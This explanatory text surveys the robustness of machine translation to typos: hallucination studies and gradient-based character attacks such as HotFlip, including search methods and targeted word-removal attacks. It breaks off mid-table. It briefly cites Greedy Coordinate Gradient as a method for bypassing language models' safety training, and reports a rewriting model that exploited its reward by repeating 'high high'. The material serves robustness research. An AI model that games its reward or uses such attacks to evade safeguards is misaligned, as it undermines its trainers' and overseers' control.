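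*Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues, 2023) found that larger models hallucinated less often when the source text contained misspellings, inserted words and capitalisation errors. The study tested translation from English into 31 languages, using the M2M family of multilingual models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, a smaller model derived from them, and the March 2023 version of ChatGPT.

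| Model | Languages with little training data | Medium | Ample |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2M, 418 million parameters | 0.261% | 0.140% | 0% |
| M2M, 1.2 billion | 0.083% | 0.035% | 0% |
| M2M, 12 billion | 0.296% | 0.017% | 0% |
| SMaLL100, 330 million (derived from M2M) | 0.213% | 0.009% | 0.017% |
| ChatGPT | 0.059% | 0.183% | 0% |

These are the average shares of sentences that turned into hallucinations. They probably understate the risk in ordinary use, because Guerreiro and colleagues tested only the 20% of sentences that the models translated best. Yet they found almost no correlation between the quality of a model's original translation and its risk of hallucinating after an edit.

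Size alone does not explain the differences. For languages with little training data, the largest M2M model hallucinated more often than the one a tenth its size. ChatGPT failed differently, sometimes answering in the wrong language, adding text or declining to translate. Most of its hallucinations disappeared when Guerreiro and colleagues asked it again.

Full hallucinations are therefore rare, even in models whose translations get much worse when the input has misspellings. This agrees with the earlier estimate that most of the lost BLEU comes from the altered words themselves. Hallucinations do more harm per sentence but account for little of the fall in the average score.

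### Why the translation leaves the source behind

A common explanation is that the decoder stops using the source and continues its own text. Testing this requires measuring how much of each prediction comes from the source. One method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the predicted word and works back through the network, dividing the credit among the inputs at every layer. At each step, the shares of the source symbols and of the target symbols produced so far add up to 1, and the source's contribution is the total share of the source symbols. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, made an English-French model continue from the beginning of an unrelated French sentence. The source's contribution dropped sharply at every later position, even when the unrelated beginning was only one symbol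 long. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, found a similar drop with another method, ALTI+, after inserting an "unknown" marker into a German-English model's own output.

Both experiments damaged the partial translation and left the source sentence clean. They show that one wrong word in the output can be enough to detach the rest of the translation from the source, but not that a misspelled source causes this. Xu and colleagues examined actual hallucinations after edits to the source and found the opposite pattern, with the source contributing slightly more to the hallucinations than to the good translations.

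When the model hallucinated, it drew on a smaller set of source symbols, mostly near the beginning of the sentence, and kept drawing on the same ones. In a normal translation, the important source symbols change as the decoder moves from word to word. Xu and colleagues measured how similar the source contributions were from one stretch of output to the next. The average similarity was 3.16 standard deviations higher for hallucinations that contained repetitive loops, and 2.16 higher for the more fluent ones.

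The bias towards the beginning appeared even when the misspellings were at random positions. So for edited input, the best-supported description is that the decoder gets stuck on a few source symbols. This describes what happens inside the model during the failure, but does not establish what triggers it.

The first explanation fits hallucinations that occur without any edit better. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, used 3,415 German-English translations labelled by professional annotators, 323 of them hallucinations. When a randomly chosen fully detached translation was compared with a randomly chosen translation from the rest, ALTI+ gave the detached one a lower source contribution 98.7% of the time. For hallucinations of all kinds the figure was 84.9%, only slightly above the 83.0% for the model's own probability score.

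The two results need not conflict, because the studies differ in language pair, method of measurement and type of hallucination. But models seem to fail in related ways on edited and unedited sentences. Xu and colleagues trained a small detector on hallucinations caused by their edits, and it also detected many natural ones. It relied mainly on the static pattern of source contributions.

Attention weights are a less reliable guide, because a model can attend to a symbol without taking much information from it. Several researchers noticed that a hallucinating model gives much of its attention to the end-of-sentence marker, which carries little meaning. Ferrando and colleagues found that the more weight the marker receives, the more the decoder skips the source and draws on its own earlier words. Yet in Xu and colleagues' sample, the marker's measured contribution was about the same in hallucinations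 (10.8%) as in good translations (11.2%).

Another explanation involves memorisation. A model may have learned some training sentences as wholes, so that a small change leaves it without a stored translation or a general way of producing one. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, tested this by training ten small German-English models on different random parts of the same data. They scored each sentence's memorisation as the difference in translation quality between models that had seen it in training and models that had not:

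$$\text{mem}(i) = \text{average score with } i \text{ in training} - \text{average score without } i$$

They then took the 100 most memorised sentences and 100 others, and inserted each of 30 common words at the beginning of every sentence. At least one insertion caused a hallucination in 51 of the memorised sentences, but in only one of the others. When they measured memorisation by exact matches with the reference instead of by chrF, the counts were 8 memorised sentences and 4 others.

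This is strong evidence that memorisation makes small models fragile, but the edits were whole words, and none of these studies repeated the test with typos. A misspelling might affect memorised sentences in the same way, particularly near the beginning, but that is conjecture.

In standard training, the decoder always receives the correct previous words, so it never practises recovering from its own mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias. In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) trained a German-English model on medical text and tested it on computer manuals, legal texts, subtitles and the Koran. The model translated *Wir haben ihn gefunden* ("We found him") as "Do not pass it". On these unfamiliar subjects, 33% to 35% of its translations were hallucinations, compared with 1% to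 2% on medical text.

Wang and Sennrich also measured the probability that the model gave to correct translations and to random medical sentences. After the first few words, the two were about equal. A hallucination that survives the first few steps therefore incurs little further penalty relative to a correct translation, and a wide beam makes survival more likely. With one version of the model, the hallucination rate rose from 27% with a beam of 1 to 39% with a beam of 50.

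They then continued training the model by having it learn from the overall quality of its own translations. This reduced the share of hallucinations from 35% to 29% in one version and from 33% to 26% in another. Exposure bias is therefore at most a partial cause. They tested sentences on unfamiliar subjects, not misspelled ones, so it is only plausible that misspellings have the same effect.

Agarwal and colleagues looked for the cause of hallucination in the decoder's dynamics and reported signs of it in measures of the decoder's stability. But according to Raunak and colleagues, attempts to base a remedy on that idea were inconclusive.

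### Encoders that cannot see the order of letters

If letter order causes so much trouble, an encoder could ignore it. Belinkov and Bisk tried this with a model they called meanChar, which represents a word of $n$ letters by the average of its character vectors:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i$$

The order of the letters has no effect on an average, so scrambling a word leaves its vector exactly the same. The rest of the model resembles charCNN. Both of the models in this table learned from clean text:

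| Source language and model | Clean | Fully Random | Keyboard Typo | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, charCNN | 42.54 | 1.71 | 8.26 | 17.42 |
| French, meanChar | 34.26 | 34.26 | 4.27 | 12.58 |
| German, charCNN | 34.79 | 1.02 | 6.40 | 14.02 |
| German, meanChar | 27.53 | 27.53 | 3.34 | 9.41 |
| Czech, charCNN | 25.99 | 1.50 | 7.13 | 10.20 |
| Czech, meanChar | 3.73 | 3.73 | 2.06 | 3.25 |

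On fully scrambled French, meanChar scores 34.26 BLEU while charCNN scores below 2. But on clean text meanChar scores about 8 BLEU lower than charCNN, partly because it gives words that contain the same letters the same vector. The French words *chien* ("dog") and *niche* ("kennel") share a vector, as do the German words *ein* ("a") and *nie* ("never"), so the model has to use the surrounding words to tell them apart.

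The model that averages character embeddings translates text with keyboard typos and natural errors worse than charCNN does. Flipping one letter in a five-letter word changes the word's vector by only a fifth of the difference between the two letters' embeddings, but the averages of different words may lie so close together that even a small shift moves the vector towards another word.

The Czech model fails even on clean text. Belinkov and Bisk suggest that Czech word formation is too complex for averaged letters, and many Czech endings differ by a single letter. But part of the failure may come from the training run. When they trained the same model on a mixture of scrambled and misspelled Czech, it scored 9.97 on scrambled text. Scrambling makes no difference to meanChar, so this model had in effect learned from a mixture of clean and misspelled sentences. It still translated clean words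 better than the model trained only on clean text.

A more flexible approach is to translate from pictures of text, which Peters and Martins mention among the proposed remedies and credit to Salesky and colleagues (2021). The encoder receives an image of the sentence instead of a list of symbols from a fixed vocabulary, so a typo changes only a small area of the picture and can't split a word into unfamiliar units. The approach should help most when an attacker replaces a letter with a lookalike, such as a Latin *a* with a Cyrillic *а*. A model that reads text treats the two as unrelated symbols because they have different codes, but in most fonts they look almost the same. The approach doesn't have this advantage when an edit produces another real word.

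### Whether character input is more robust than subwords

On balance, character input makes a model somewhat more robust to light misspelling, but not to heavy damage. Peters and Martins call the evidence on character and byte models mixed, and part of the disagreement depends on how one compares systems that differ on clean text. Belinkov and Bisk's char2char model starts several points below their BPE model, Nematus, so its final score can be lower even if it loses less. The share of its clean score that each model keeps gives a different picture:

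| Noise in every eligible word | German, char2char | German, Nematus | Czech, char2char | Czech, Nematus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 42% | 31% | 44% | 40% |
| Swap | 19% | 10% | 15% | 10% |
| Middle Random | 18% | 15% | 16% | 14% |
| Keyboard Typo | 10% | 2% | 11% | 5% |
| Fully Random | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2% |

The character model keeps more of its translation quality in nearly every case. Its relative advantage is largest for keyboard typos, as one would expect if typos break up BPE units but leave most character patterns intact. When a program shuffles all the letters in a word, neither model produces a useful translation.

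The comparison is imperfect because different groups built the two systems and used different decoders. Heigold and colleagues ran a fairer test, in which both systems produced BPE units. Under light swap noise, their character-based system kept 81% of its clean score and the BPE system kept 63%. This is a real advantage for an ordinary careless writer, and the character-based system scored only 0.9 BLEU lower than the BPE system on clean text.

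But the choice of input units is only one of several factors that affect robustness. NLLB uses subword units and has no special protection against typos, yet Peters and Martins found it far more robust than small subword models. Tests with random errors don't show how a character model would fare against an attacker who picks the most damaging edit, since a model that takes each letter as input also lets the attacker adjust that input one letter at a time.

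## Finding harmful edits with gradients

Even an attacker who has a model's parameters cannot try every combination of edits. Ebrahimi and colleagues' attack on charCNN translation models therefore uses gradients to estimate the effect of each edit. It extends the earlier *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which attacked a classifier that sorted news articles into four topics and built its word vectors from characters in the same way as charCNN. In one article about the South African township of Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the classifier's prediction from "World" (57% confidence) to "Sci/Tech" (95%).

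By altering at most 10% of an article's characters, HotFlip made the classifier choose a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence for more than nine in ten articles. When the required confidence was only 50%, it altered 4.18% of the characters on average.

### Estimating the effect of a flip

The method first represents each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every symbol in the alphabet. The entry for the character is 1 and the others are 0. In an alphabet of only *a*, *b* and *c*, the letter *a* is $(1, 0, 0)$ and *b* is $(0, 1, 0)$. Flipping *a* to *b* means adding the vector $v = (-1, +1, 0)$.

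A model normally looks up a character's learned vector in a table. Multiplying the character's one-hot vector by the table gives the same result, because the 1 selects one row and the 0s remove the rest. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) explains that the multiplication is useful because it has a derivative, unlike the lookup. The attacker can therefore compute how fast the loss $J$ would change if an entry of the one-hot vector moved slightly away from 0 or 1, even though such intermediate values don't correspond to real text.

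For a small change $v$ to the input, the loss changes by approximately the gradient multiplied by $v$:

$$J(x + v, y) - J(x, y) \approx \nabla_x J(x, y) \cdot v$$

A flip changes only two entries, so all the other terms are zero. If $x_{ij}$ is the one-hot vector of the $j$-th character in the $i$-th word, the estimated rise in loss from flipping $a$ to $b$ is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{ij}^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{ij}^{(a)}}$$

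For example, suppose the current letter is *e* and its gradient is 0.2, while the gradients for *k* and *o* at the same position are 1.1 and −0.3. The estimated change in loss is $1.1 - 0.2 = +0.9$ for flipping *e* to *k* and $-0.3 - 0.2 = -0.5$ for flipping *e* to *o*. An attacker who wants to make the translation worse would choose *k*, because flipping to *o* should make the correct translation slightly more probable.

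The same estimate can also be written as $(e_b - e_a) \cdot g$, where $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the model's learned vectors for the old and new letters, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector at that position. A flip therefore gets a high score when the new letter's vector differs from the old one's in a direction that raises the loss.

### What the estimate saves

If a sentence has 20 words, the model reserves 10 character positions for each word, and the alphabet has 100 symbols, there are $20 \times 10 \times 100 = 20{,}000$ possible flips to score. Measuring the effect of each flip exactly would take a separate forward pass, in which the model processes the edited sentence and computes the loss.

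The gradient method needs one forward pass on the original sentence and one backward pass, which computes the derivatives of the loss with respect to all 20,000 entries. Scoring a flip then takes a single subtraction. The attacker still has to search for the highest score, but that takes little computation compared with running the network thousands of times. *AutoPrompt* (2020), which uses the same estimate to choose words for prompts, reports a similar amount of computation, roughly one forward and one backward pass for the whole vocabulary.

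The attacker also needs the correct translation $y$ to compute the loss and its gradient. A test set already includes correct translations. For any other sentence, the attacker would have to translate it first or treat the model's own output as correct.

### Insertions, deletions and swaps

HotFlip treats other edits as several flips made together. The model fills the unused positions at the end of each word with a padding symbol, so an insertion or deletion shifts the later letters along and uses up or adds one padding symbol. For the German word *Wort* ("word"), the edits look like this:

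| Edit | Result | Equivalent flips |
|---|---|---|
| Flip | *Wokt* | *r* → *k* |
| Swap | *Wrot* | *o* → *r*, *r* → *o* |
| Delete | *Wrt* | *o* → *r*, *r* → *t*, *t* → padding |
| Insert | *Woxrt* | *r* → *x*, *t* → *r*, padding → *t* |

The estimate for the whole edit is the sum of the estimates for its flips:

$$\sum_{j' \text{ changed}} \left( \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{ij'}^{(\text{new})}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{ij'}^{(\text{old})}} \right)$$

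An edit made of many flips can get a large estimate because it sums more terms. HotFlip corrects for this by dividing the estimate by the length of the edit's vector. For $N$ flips, the vector has $N$ entries of −1 and $N$ of +1, so its length is $\sqrt{2N}$. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an insertion made of three flips has an estimate of 1.8 and a single flip has one of 1.2. After the division, the insertion scores $1.8/\sqrt{6} \approx 0.73$ and the flip scores $1.2/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.85$, so the flip ranks first.

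In the translation experiments, Ebrahimi and colleagues tried this correction and a similar one that divides by $2N$, but neither made much difference. They also added swaps, which HotFlip did not have. In the news experiments, about 80% of HotFlip's edits were flips, and deletions were twice as common as insertions.

### Choosing several edits

One edit rarely ruins a whole translation, so an attack usually needs several. Each edit changes the input, and therefore the gradients for all the other edits, so the edits with the highest individual scores don't necessarily form the best set. The three search procedures differ in how often they recompute the gradients.

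**One-shot search** computes them only once:

1. Run one forward and one backward pass on the original sentence.
2. In each word, find the edit with the highest estimate.
3. Apply all these edits together.

Choosing one edit per word gives a 20-word sentence 20 edits with the computation needed for one. HotFlip's similar procedure ranked all the flips in the text and applied the best ones wherever they were. Choosing edits word by word avoids that ranking and spreads them evenly across the sentence. The method is fast enough to perturb sentences during training, but it ignores how the edits affect one another.

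**Greedy search** makes one edit at a time:

1. Run a forward and a backward pass on the current sentence.
2. Apply the single best edit anywhere in it.
3. Repeat with the edited sentence until the attack succeeds or the budget runs out.

This takes earlier edits into account but never reverses them. It can miss two edits that have little effect separately but a large effect together, such as the pair of flips described earlier that changes every six-letter window in *Psychotherapeut*.

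**Beam search** keeps several partly edited sentences:

1. Run a forward and a backward pass on each of the $b$ sentences in the beam.
2. Score every possible next edit of each sentence.
3. Keep the $b$ edited sentences with the highest scores, and repeat.

HotFlip scored a sequence of edits by adding up their estimates. But the forward pass at each step has already measured the true loss after the earlier edits, so Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced the old estimates with this measurement. If $x_k$ is the sentence after $k$ edits and $v$ is the next edit, the new score is

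$$J(x_k, y) + \nabla_x J(x_k, y) \cdot v$$

A made-up example shows why this can change which sequence the attacker chooses. Suppose the original loss is 5.0, and the first edits of two sequences are estimated to raise it by 2.0 and 1.5. When the attacker runs the model, the first sequence's edit raises the loss by only 0.5, while the second's raises it by 1.9. The next edit in each sequence is estimated to add 1.0. HotFlip's score still ranks the first sequence higher, by 3.0 to 2.5, but the new score ranks the second higher, by 7.9 to 6.5. Ebrahimi and colleagues report that the new score worked better in practice.

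For their greedy and beam attacks on translation, they allowed edits to at most 20% of the characters. In a sentence of 120 characters, the budget is therefore 24 edits. The costs are:

| Search | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 1 | 1 |
| Greedy, 24 edits | 24 | 24 |
| Beam of width 5, 24 edits | about 120 | about 120 |
| Beam of width 5, every flip measured exactly | about 1.4 million | 0 |

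The last row is the product of the 120 beam steps, 120 characters and 100 symbols. The gradient beam search needs slightly fewer than 120 passes because the first step has only one sentence to process.

Ebrahimi and colleagues used one-shot search for untargeted attacks, greedy search for removing a word and beam search for replacing one. Their results therefore do not show how much each search improves on the others for the same task. A cleaner comparison comes from Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019), in *White-to-Black*, who used HotFlip to disguise toxic comments from a character-level classifier:

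| Search | Average flips, all comments | Average flips, easier 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 56.0 | 24.57 |
| HotFlip, beam of 1 (greedy) | 13.8 | 2.24 |
| HotFlip, beam of 5 | 4.6 | 2.18 |
| HotFlip, beam of 10 | 4.5 | 2.16 |
| HotFlip+, beam of 3 | 3.2 | 1.66 |

The other 15% of the comments mostly consisted of repeated profanities, so the attack had to disguise many words. Beam search made a large difference for these comments but almost none for the rest, and widening the beam from 5 to 10 helped little. A beam of 5 was only slightly slower per comment than greedy search, because it needed fewer flips.

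In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) reached a compatible conclusion for attacks without gradients. They recommend greedy search for long inputs or when time is short, and beam search or a similarly thorough method otherwise.

### The vocabulary rule

The estimate does not prevent the attacker from turning one real word into another. Flipping *nacht* ("night") to *nackt* ("naked") could greatly raise the loss without exposing any fault in the model.

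This is why the translation attack, like HotFlip before it, rejects edits that produce a word in the vocabulary. The attacker goes down the ranked list, skips *nackt*, and takes the next edit that produces an unknown string. Applying the rule only requires checking a list of words.

The rule also excludes some errors that people really make, such as *zieht* for *sieht*. A reader would often correct such an error from the context, so a system that fails to do so arguably has a real weakness. The rule reduces false alarms but leaves this weakness untested.

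A model can represent a string that is not a word much like a real word. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared the vectors of edited words in the news classifier with those of known words. The closest known word to *loral* (edited from *local*) was *moral*, the closest to *taln* (from *talk*) was *tall*, and the closest to *pas!t* (from *past*) was *pasturing*. All three edits follow the rule, and a person reading the full sentence would probably guess the original word.

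They also checked whether people could still understand the edited articles. At least three crowd workers labelled the topic of each of 600 articles, half of which contained edits that had fooled the classifier. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on clean articles and 85.71% on edited ones. This is good evidence that the edits rarely changed an article's topic, but a reader can recognise a sports story without understanding every word. The result does not apply directly to translation, which depends much more on each word.

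The need to preserve meaning is also why this literature concentrates on characters. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019) uses the same gradient estimate to rank replacements for whole words, but replacing a word is much more likely to change the sentence's meaning than changing a character.

### How accurate the estimate is

To test the estimate on translation, Ebrahimi and colleagues flipped one letter in every word of each German test sentence, choosing the flip with the highest estimate. They compared the sum of the estimates for each sentence with the true rise in loss. The Spearman rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 means the two rankings of the sentences are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. They concluded that the estimate is good enough for ranking edits.

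The test is indirect because the correlation compares totals across sentences, while an attacker needs to rank the possible edits within one sentence. Both totals are sums over words, so they tend to be larger for longer sentences, and part of the correlation may come from sentence length alone.

Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, made the more direct comparison, though for attacks on search systems. They replaced tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model takes as input, and compared the gradient's ranking of the replacements with the true ranking. The gradient's first choice was the best replacement only 9% of the time, and the best replacement was in its top ten 58% of the time. This is far better than chance with tens of thousands of tokens to choose from, but an attacker who uses only the first choice will usually miss the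 best replacement.

Gradient estimates of a flip's effect can be inaccurate, mainly because the gradient measures the slope of the loss at the current input, and that slope can change a lot as the flip moves the input from one letter to another. Suppose the model gives the correct next word a probability of 0.99 against one alternative, and a flip lowers the correct word's score, before the softmax, by 5. At a probability of 0.99 the loss has a slope of only 0.01 per unit of score, so the linear estimate of the rise in loss is $5 \times 0.01 = 0.05$. The probability actually falls to about 0.40 and the loss rises by about 0.91, 18 times the estimate.

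This example is invented, but it fits what Ebrahimi and colleagues observed. Their estimates varied less from sentence to sentence than the true increases did, which they attribute to the linear approximation. Estimates can be much too small and still be useful if they are too small to a similar degree for all edits. The ranking becomes less accurate when the curve bends more for some edits than for others.

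The design of charCNN adds another source of error. For each filter, the gradient covers only the letters in the window with the strongest response. It does not show which window would have the strongest response if a flip weakened the current one, or what new matches a flip might create elsewhere in the word.

Insertions and deletions should be especially hard to estimate for the same reason. Adding a letter at the beginning of *Psychotherapeut* shifts *therap* one place to the right, where a filter that detects *therap* still gives the same response. But the estimate treats the shift as replacing all six letters in the old position, as if the pattern had disappeared. The sum can therefore include large effects that do not occur.

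How much these errors hinder an attacker depends on the task. Ebrahimi, Lowd and colleagues report on their *HotFlip* conference poster that the gradient search needed on average one more flip to fool the news classifier, but ran much faster. HotFlip+, a variant by Gil and colleagues, uses gradients only to shortlist edits, then runs the classifier on each one. It needed 3.2 flips per comment, compared with 4.6 for ordinary HotFlip with a beam of 5, but took more than five times as long.

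Later methods have mostly adopted this two-stage approach. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, search for prompts that make a language model produce a given kind of output. They note that first-order approximations "degrade with distance", so they average the gradients at several randomly chosen tokens instead of using only the gradient at the current one, which worked better in their experiments. They then compute the exact score for the top-ranked tokens.

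### Models that read larger units

*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the character version of the attack works only on models that take characters as input. A subword model has one-hot vectors for units such as *low* and *er*, but none for the letters inside them. The gradient can therefore estimate the effect of replacing one unit with another, but not the effect of turning *lower* into *lwoer*, which replaces two units with four.

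*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) measured how much noise changes the sequence of units that a tokenizer splits text into. At the same noise level, character noise changed the sequence by 66% to 86% of its original length, depending on the tokenizer, while word noise changed it by only 9% to 11%. Part of the gap probably arises because character noise affects more words. Still, after character noise, most of a subword model's input consists of different units in different positions, and a gradient computed on the original sentence gives little information about such changes.

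Abad Rocamora and colleagues test character edits on the model itself. They first find the positions where a change has the largest effect, so they don't have to try every edit. By their formula, a sentence of 120 characters with a 100-symbol alphabet has up to 24,341 neighbours that differ by one replaced, inserted or deleted character.

Later attacks that replace whole tokens also use the gradient estimate. Cardoso and colleagues describe Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a widely used method from 2023 for finding prompts that bypass a language model's safety training. It picks a position at random, samples replacements from the tokens with the best gradient scores, runs the model on each resulting prompt and keeps the best one. They use the same kind of replacement in their own method to find text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a language model.

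Some recent work does not use gradients on the source text. In *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to rewrite English sentences so that they are harder to translate. They rewarded the model for lowering an automatic estimate of translation quality, and for using correct grammar and staying close to the original in length and meaning. The rewrites lowered the average COMET score for translations into Italian from 0.63 to 0.48. Without this training, the same model's rewrites gave a score of 0.64, although its instructions also asked for difficult sentences.

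These rewrites are grammatical sentences without obvious typos, so they test different weaknesses from character edits. They can also stray further from the original meaning, since a rewrite only had to pass a similarity threshold of 0.70. Late in training, the rewriting model learned to exploit its reward and produced the word pair "high high" 1,965 times, so Zogaj and colleagues used an earlier version.

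### Untargeted attacks compared with random edits

If gradients identify harmful edits, a white-box attack should lower BLEU much more than random edits of the same kind. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested this with one-shot attacks on their French, German and Czech models. The white-box attacker applied the edit with the highest estimate to each word, while the black-box attacker applied a random one. Lower scores mean more damage:

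| Edit and attacker | French | German | Czech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip, white-box | 4.27 | 4.50 | 4.31 |
| Flip, random | 6.98 | 6.87 | 6.09 |
| Insert, white-box | 4.74 | 3.91 | 4.66 |
| Insert, random | 4.85 | 4.31 | 5.86 |
| Delete, white-box | 4.99 | 5.63 | 6.30 |
| Delete, random | 5.86 | 5.73 | 6.62 |
| Swap, white-box | 4.87 | 4.94 | 6.05 |
| Swap, random | 5.20 | 4.74 | 5.82 |

On clean text, the same models score 37.54 for French, 31.81 for German and 26.44 for Czech. The clean and attacked scores come from different decoders, but they clearly show that one edit per word destroys most of the translation, whether or not the attacker has the model's parameters.

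Gradients help an attacker most with flips. In German, flips chosen with gradients lower BLEU to 4.50, while random flips lower it to 6.87. Random German swaps do slightly more damage (4.74) than swaps chosen with gradients (4.94), and the same is true of Czech swaps. The differences for swaps are small enough to be chance, but they provide no evidence that gradients help an attacker choose swaps.

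Ebrahimi and colleagues explain the pattern by the number of possible edits. A five-letter word allows four swaps and five deletions, but with a 100-symbol alphabet it allows 495 flips. An attacker who can rank the edits gains more when there are many, and a random attacker is more likely to pick a weak one. Flips and insertions can also alter one-letter words, which swaps and deletions leave unchanged.

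But the number of options cannot be the whole explanation. Insertions offer even more options than flips, yet the gradient attacker gains only 0.11 BLEU with French insertions and 0.40 with German ones. One possible reason is the error in the estimate for shifted letters, which affects insertions but not flips. Another is that random insertions already do more damage than random flips in all three languages, which leaves less room for improvement.

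Random edits already bring the German BLEU score down from about 32 to between 4 and 7, so even a perfect attacker could beat them by only a few points. The attacker also maximises the loss rather than the drop in BLEU. Once a word is wrong, making the correct word even less probable raises the loss but may not change the translation or its BLEU score.

The gap between random and gradient-based attacks was much wider against a classifier. Random flips needed 56 edits on average to disguise a toxic comment, compared with 13.8 for the greedy gradient attack and 4.6 with a beam of 5. That test counted the edits needed to reach a fixed goal, whereas the translation test fixed the number of edits at one per word and measured the damage. A translation test with only two or three edits per sentence might also have shown a larger difference between the attacks.

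Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded that untargeted damage is a poor way to compare attackers on translation models this brittle. Almost any set of edits breaks the output, so success is weak evidence of an attacker's skill. They proposed comparing attackers on goals that require precision, such as removing or replacing one chosen word while leaving the rest of the translation intact.

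## Removing or replacing a chosen word

An attacker who wants one particular mistake can keep the gradient estimate and the search, and change only the loss. For controlled and targeted attacks, Ebrahimi and colleagues use the loss on a single word instead of the whole translation. For a word $t$ at position $i$, it is

$$J(x, y_t) = -\log p(y_i = t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, x)$$

A controlled attack maximises this loss, while a targeted attack minimises it for the replacement $t'$ at the same position. Minimising a loss is the same as maximising its negative, so both attacks use the same search procedure.

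The new loss changes which edits rank highest. Suppose a German sentence contains *Krieg* ("war") and *nicht* ("not"). A flip in *Krieg* might raise the loss on the whole translation by 3.0 but the loss on "not" by only 0.1. A flip in *nicht* might raise the whole loss by 1.5, with 1.4 of that from "not". An untargeted attacker would choose the flip in *Krieg*, while a controlled attacker trying to remove "not" would choose the flip in *nicht*. The gradient is largest at the letters that affect "not" most, so the attacker doesn't need a separate program to find which source word produced it.

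Removing a word from a translation is easier than replacing it with a chosen one. A controlled attack, which removes the word $t$, succeeds when any other word becomes more probable than $t$. A targeted attack, which replaces $t$ with $t'$, must make $t'$ more probable than every other word in the vocabulary.

Besides "not", Ebrahimi and colleagues mention "joked" and "kidding" as words whose loss would corrupt the meaning. If "he joked that he would blow up the airport" becomes "he said that he would blow up the airport", a reader who doesn't know the source language has no reason to doubt the translation. They also suggest that writers could use such changes to protect sensitive information by making it harder to translate automatically.

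### Measuring success

The loss on one word does nothing to protect the other words, so an attack can remove "not" and ruin the rest of the sentence as well. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore compare the attacked translation with an ideal result. $T$ is the model's translation of the clean sentence, $T_{adv}$ is its translation of the edited sentence, and $T_p$ is $T$ with only the chosen word changed. For a controlled attack, $T_p$ has an "unknown" marker in place of the word, and for a targeted attack it has the new word. The attack counts as a success if

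$$\frac{\text{BLEU}(T, T_{adv})}{\text{BLEU}(T, T_p)} \ge \alpha$$

A higher threshold $\alpha$ requires more of the original translation to survive.

If $T$ is "the police did not find a weapon in the car", replacing "not" with the unknown marker gives a BLEU score of 65.8 against $T$. An attack that produces exactly this result has a ratio of 1. If the attack also changes "car" to "house", the ratio falls to 0.80. If it changes "weapon" instead of "car", no four-word sequence from the original remains and the ratio is 0, unless the scoring program adjusts for zero counts. The position of an unwanted error can therefore affect the ratio as much as the number of errors.

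More seriously, a completely failed attack can count as a success under this ratio. If the translation doesn't change, $T_{adv}$ equals $T$ and scores 100, so the ratio is $100/65.8 \approx 1.52$, which passes any threshold up to 1. The formula makes sense only if the chosen word has also disappeared and, in a targeted attack, the new word has appeared. Ebrahimi and colleagues describe a perfect attack in these terms, but their formula doesn't include the condition.

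The measure also treats the model's own translation as correct, so an attack can get a perfect ratio on a sentence the model had already mistranslated.

### Removing a word

Ebrahimi and colleagues compared a greedy white-box attacker with a random one that chose among flips, swaps, insertions and deletions with equal probability. The white-box attacker had a clearly higher success rate, and it needed far fewer edits:

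| Source language | Character changes, white-box | Character changes, random | Queries, white-box | Queries, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.9 | 7.7 | 2,300 | 8,900 |
| German | 1.9 | 6.5 | 1,900 | 7,800 |
| Czech | 1.5 | 5.3 | 1,200 | 6,100 |

The numbers of character changes are averages over all attacks that removed the word, regardless of their effect on the rest of the translation. Two edits are therefore usually enough to remove a word, but they may change other words too.

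The query counts include failed attempts. They are most likely totals for a whole test set of about 1,100 sentences, because a greedy attack runs the model about once per edit and could not use 1,900 queries on one sentence. On German, that would be about two queries per sentence for the white-box attacker and seven for the random one.

The white-box and black-box attacks have similar running times because the white-box attacker also has to compute and sort gradients. The white-box attack's practical advantage is that it changes two letters instead of six or seven, so the changes are easier to overlook.

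### Replacing a word

For targeted attacks, Ebrahimi and colleagues chose the new word by its probability under the model. In the easiest version, the attacker tries to replace the chosen word with the second most likely word at that point in the translation. Even this succeeded much less often than removing a word, though the white-box attacker still did significantly better than the random one. The success rate for the hundredth most likely word was less than a tenth of the rate for the second most likely.

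A lower-ranked replacement word is harder to make the model produce. Suppose the model gives the original word a probability of 0.6, the second-ranked word 0.2 and the hundredth-ranked word 0.0001. Before the softmax, the second-ranked word's score is $\ln(0.6/0.2) \approx 1.1$ below the original word's, while the hundredth-ranked word's is about 8.7 below. Closing the larger gap takes more edits, and each edit can disturb the rest of the translation.

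An attacker who wanted a specific false translation would rarely find that the model already ranked the necessary word second. The second-ranked word may also be a near-synonym of the first, making the replacement harmless. The results for the hundredth-ranked word are therefore a better guide to the danger of these attacks, and they suggest that precise, harmful replacements were difficult even against this small model.

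### The printed examples

Ebrahimi and colleagues print five attacks on their German-English model, two that remove a word and three that replace one:

| Source word | After the edits | Word in the original translation | Word after the attack | BLEU ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
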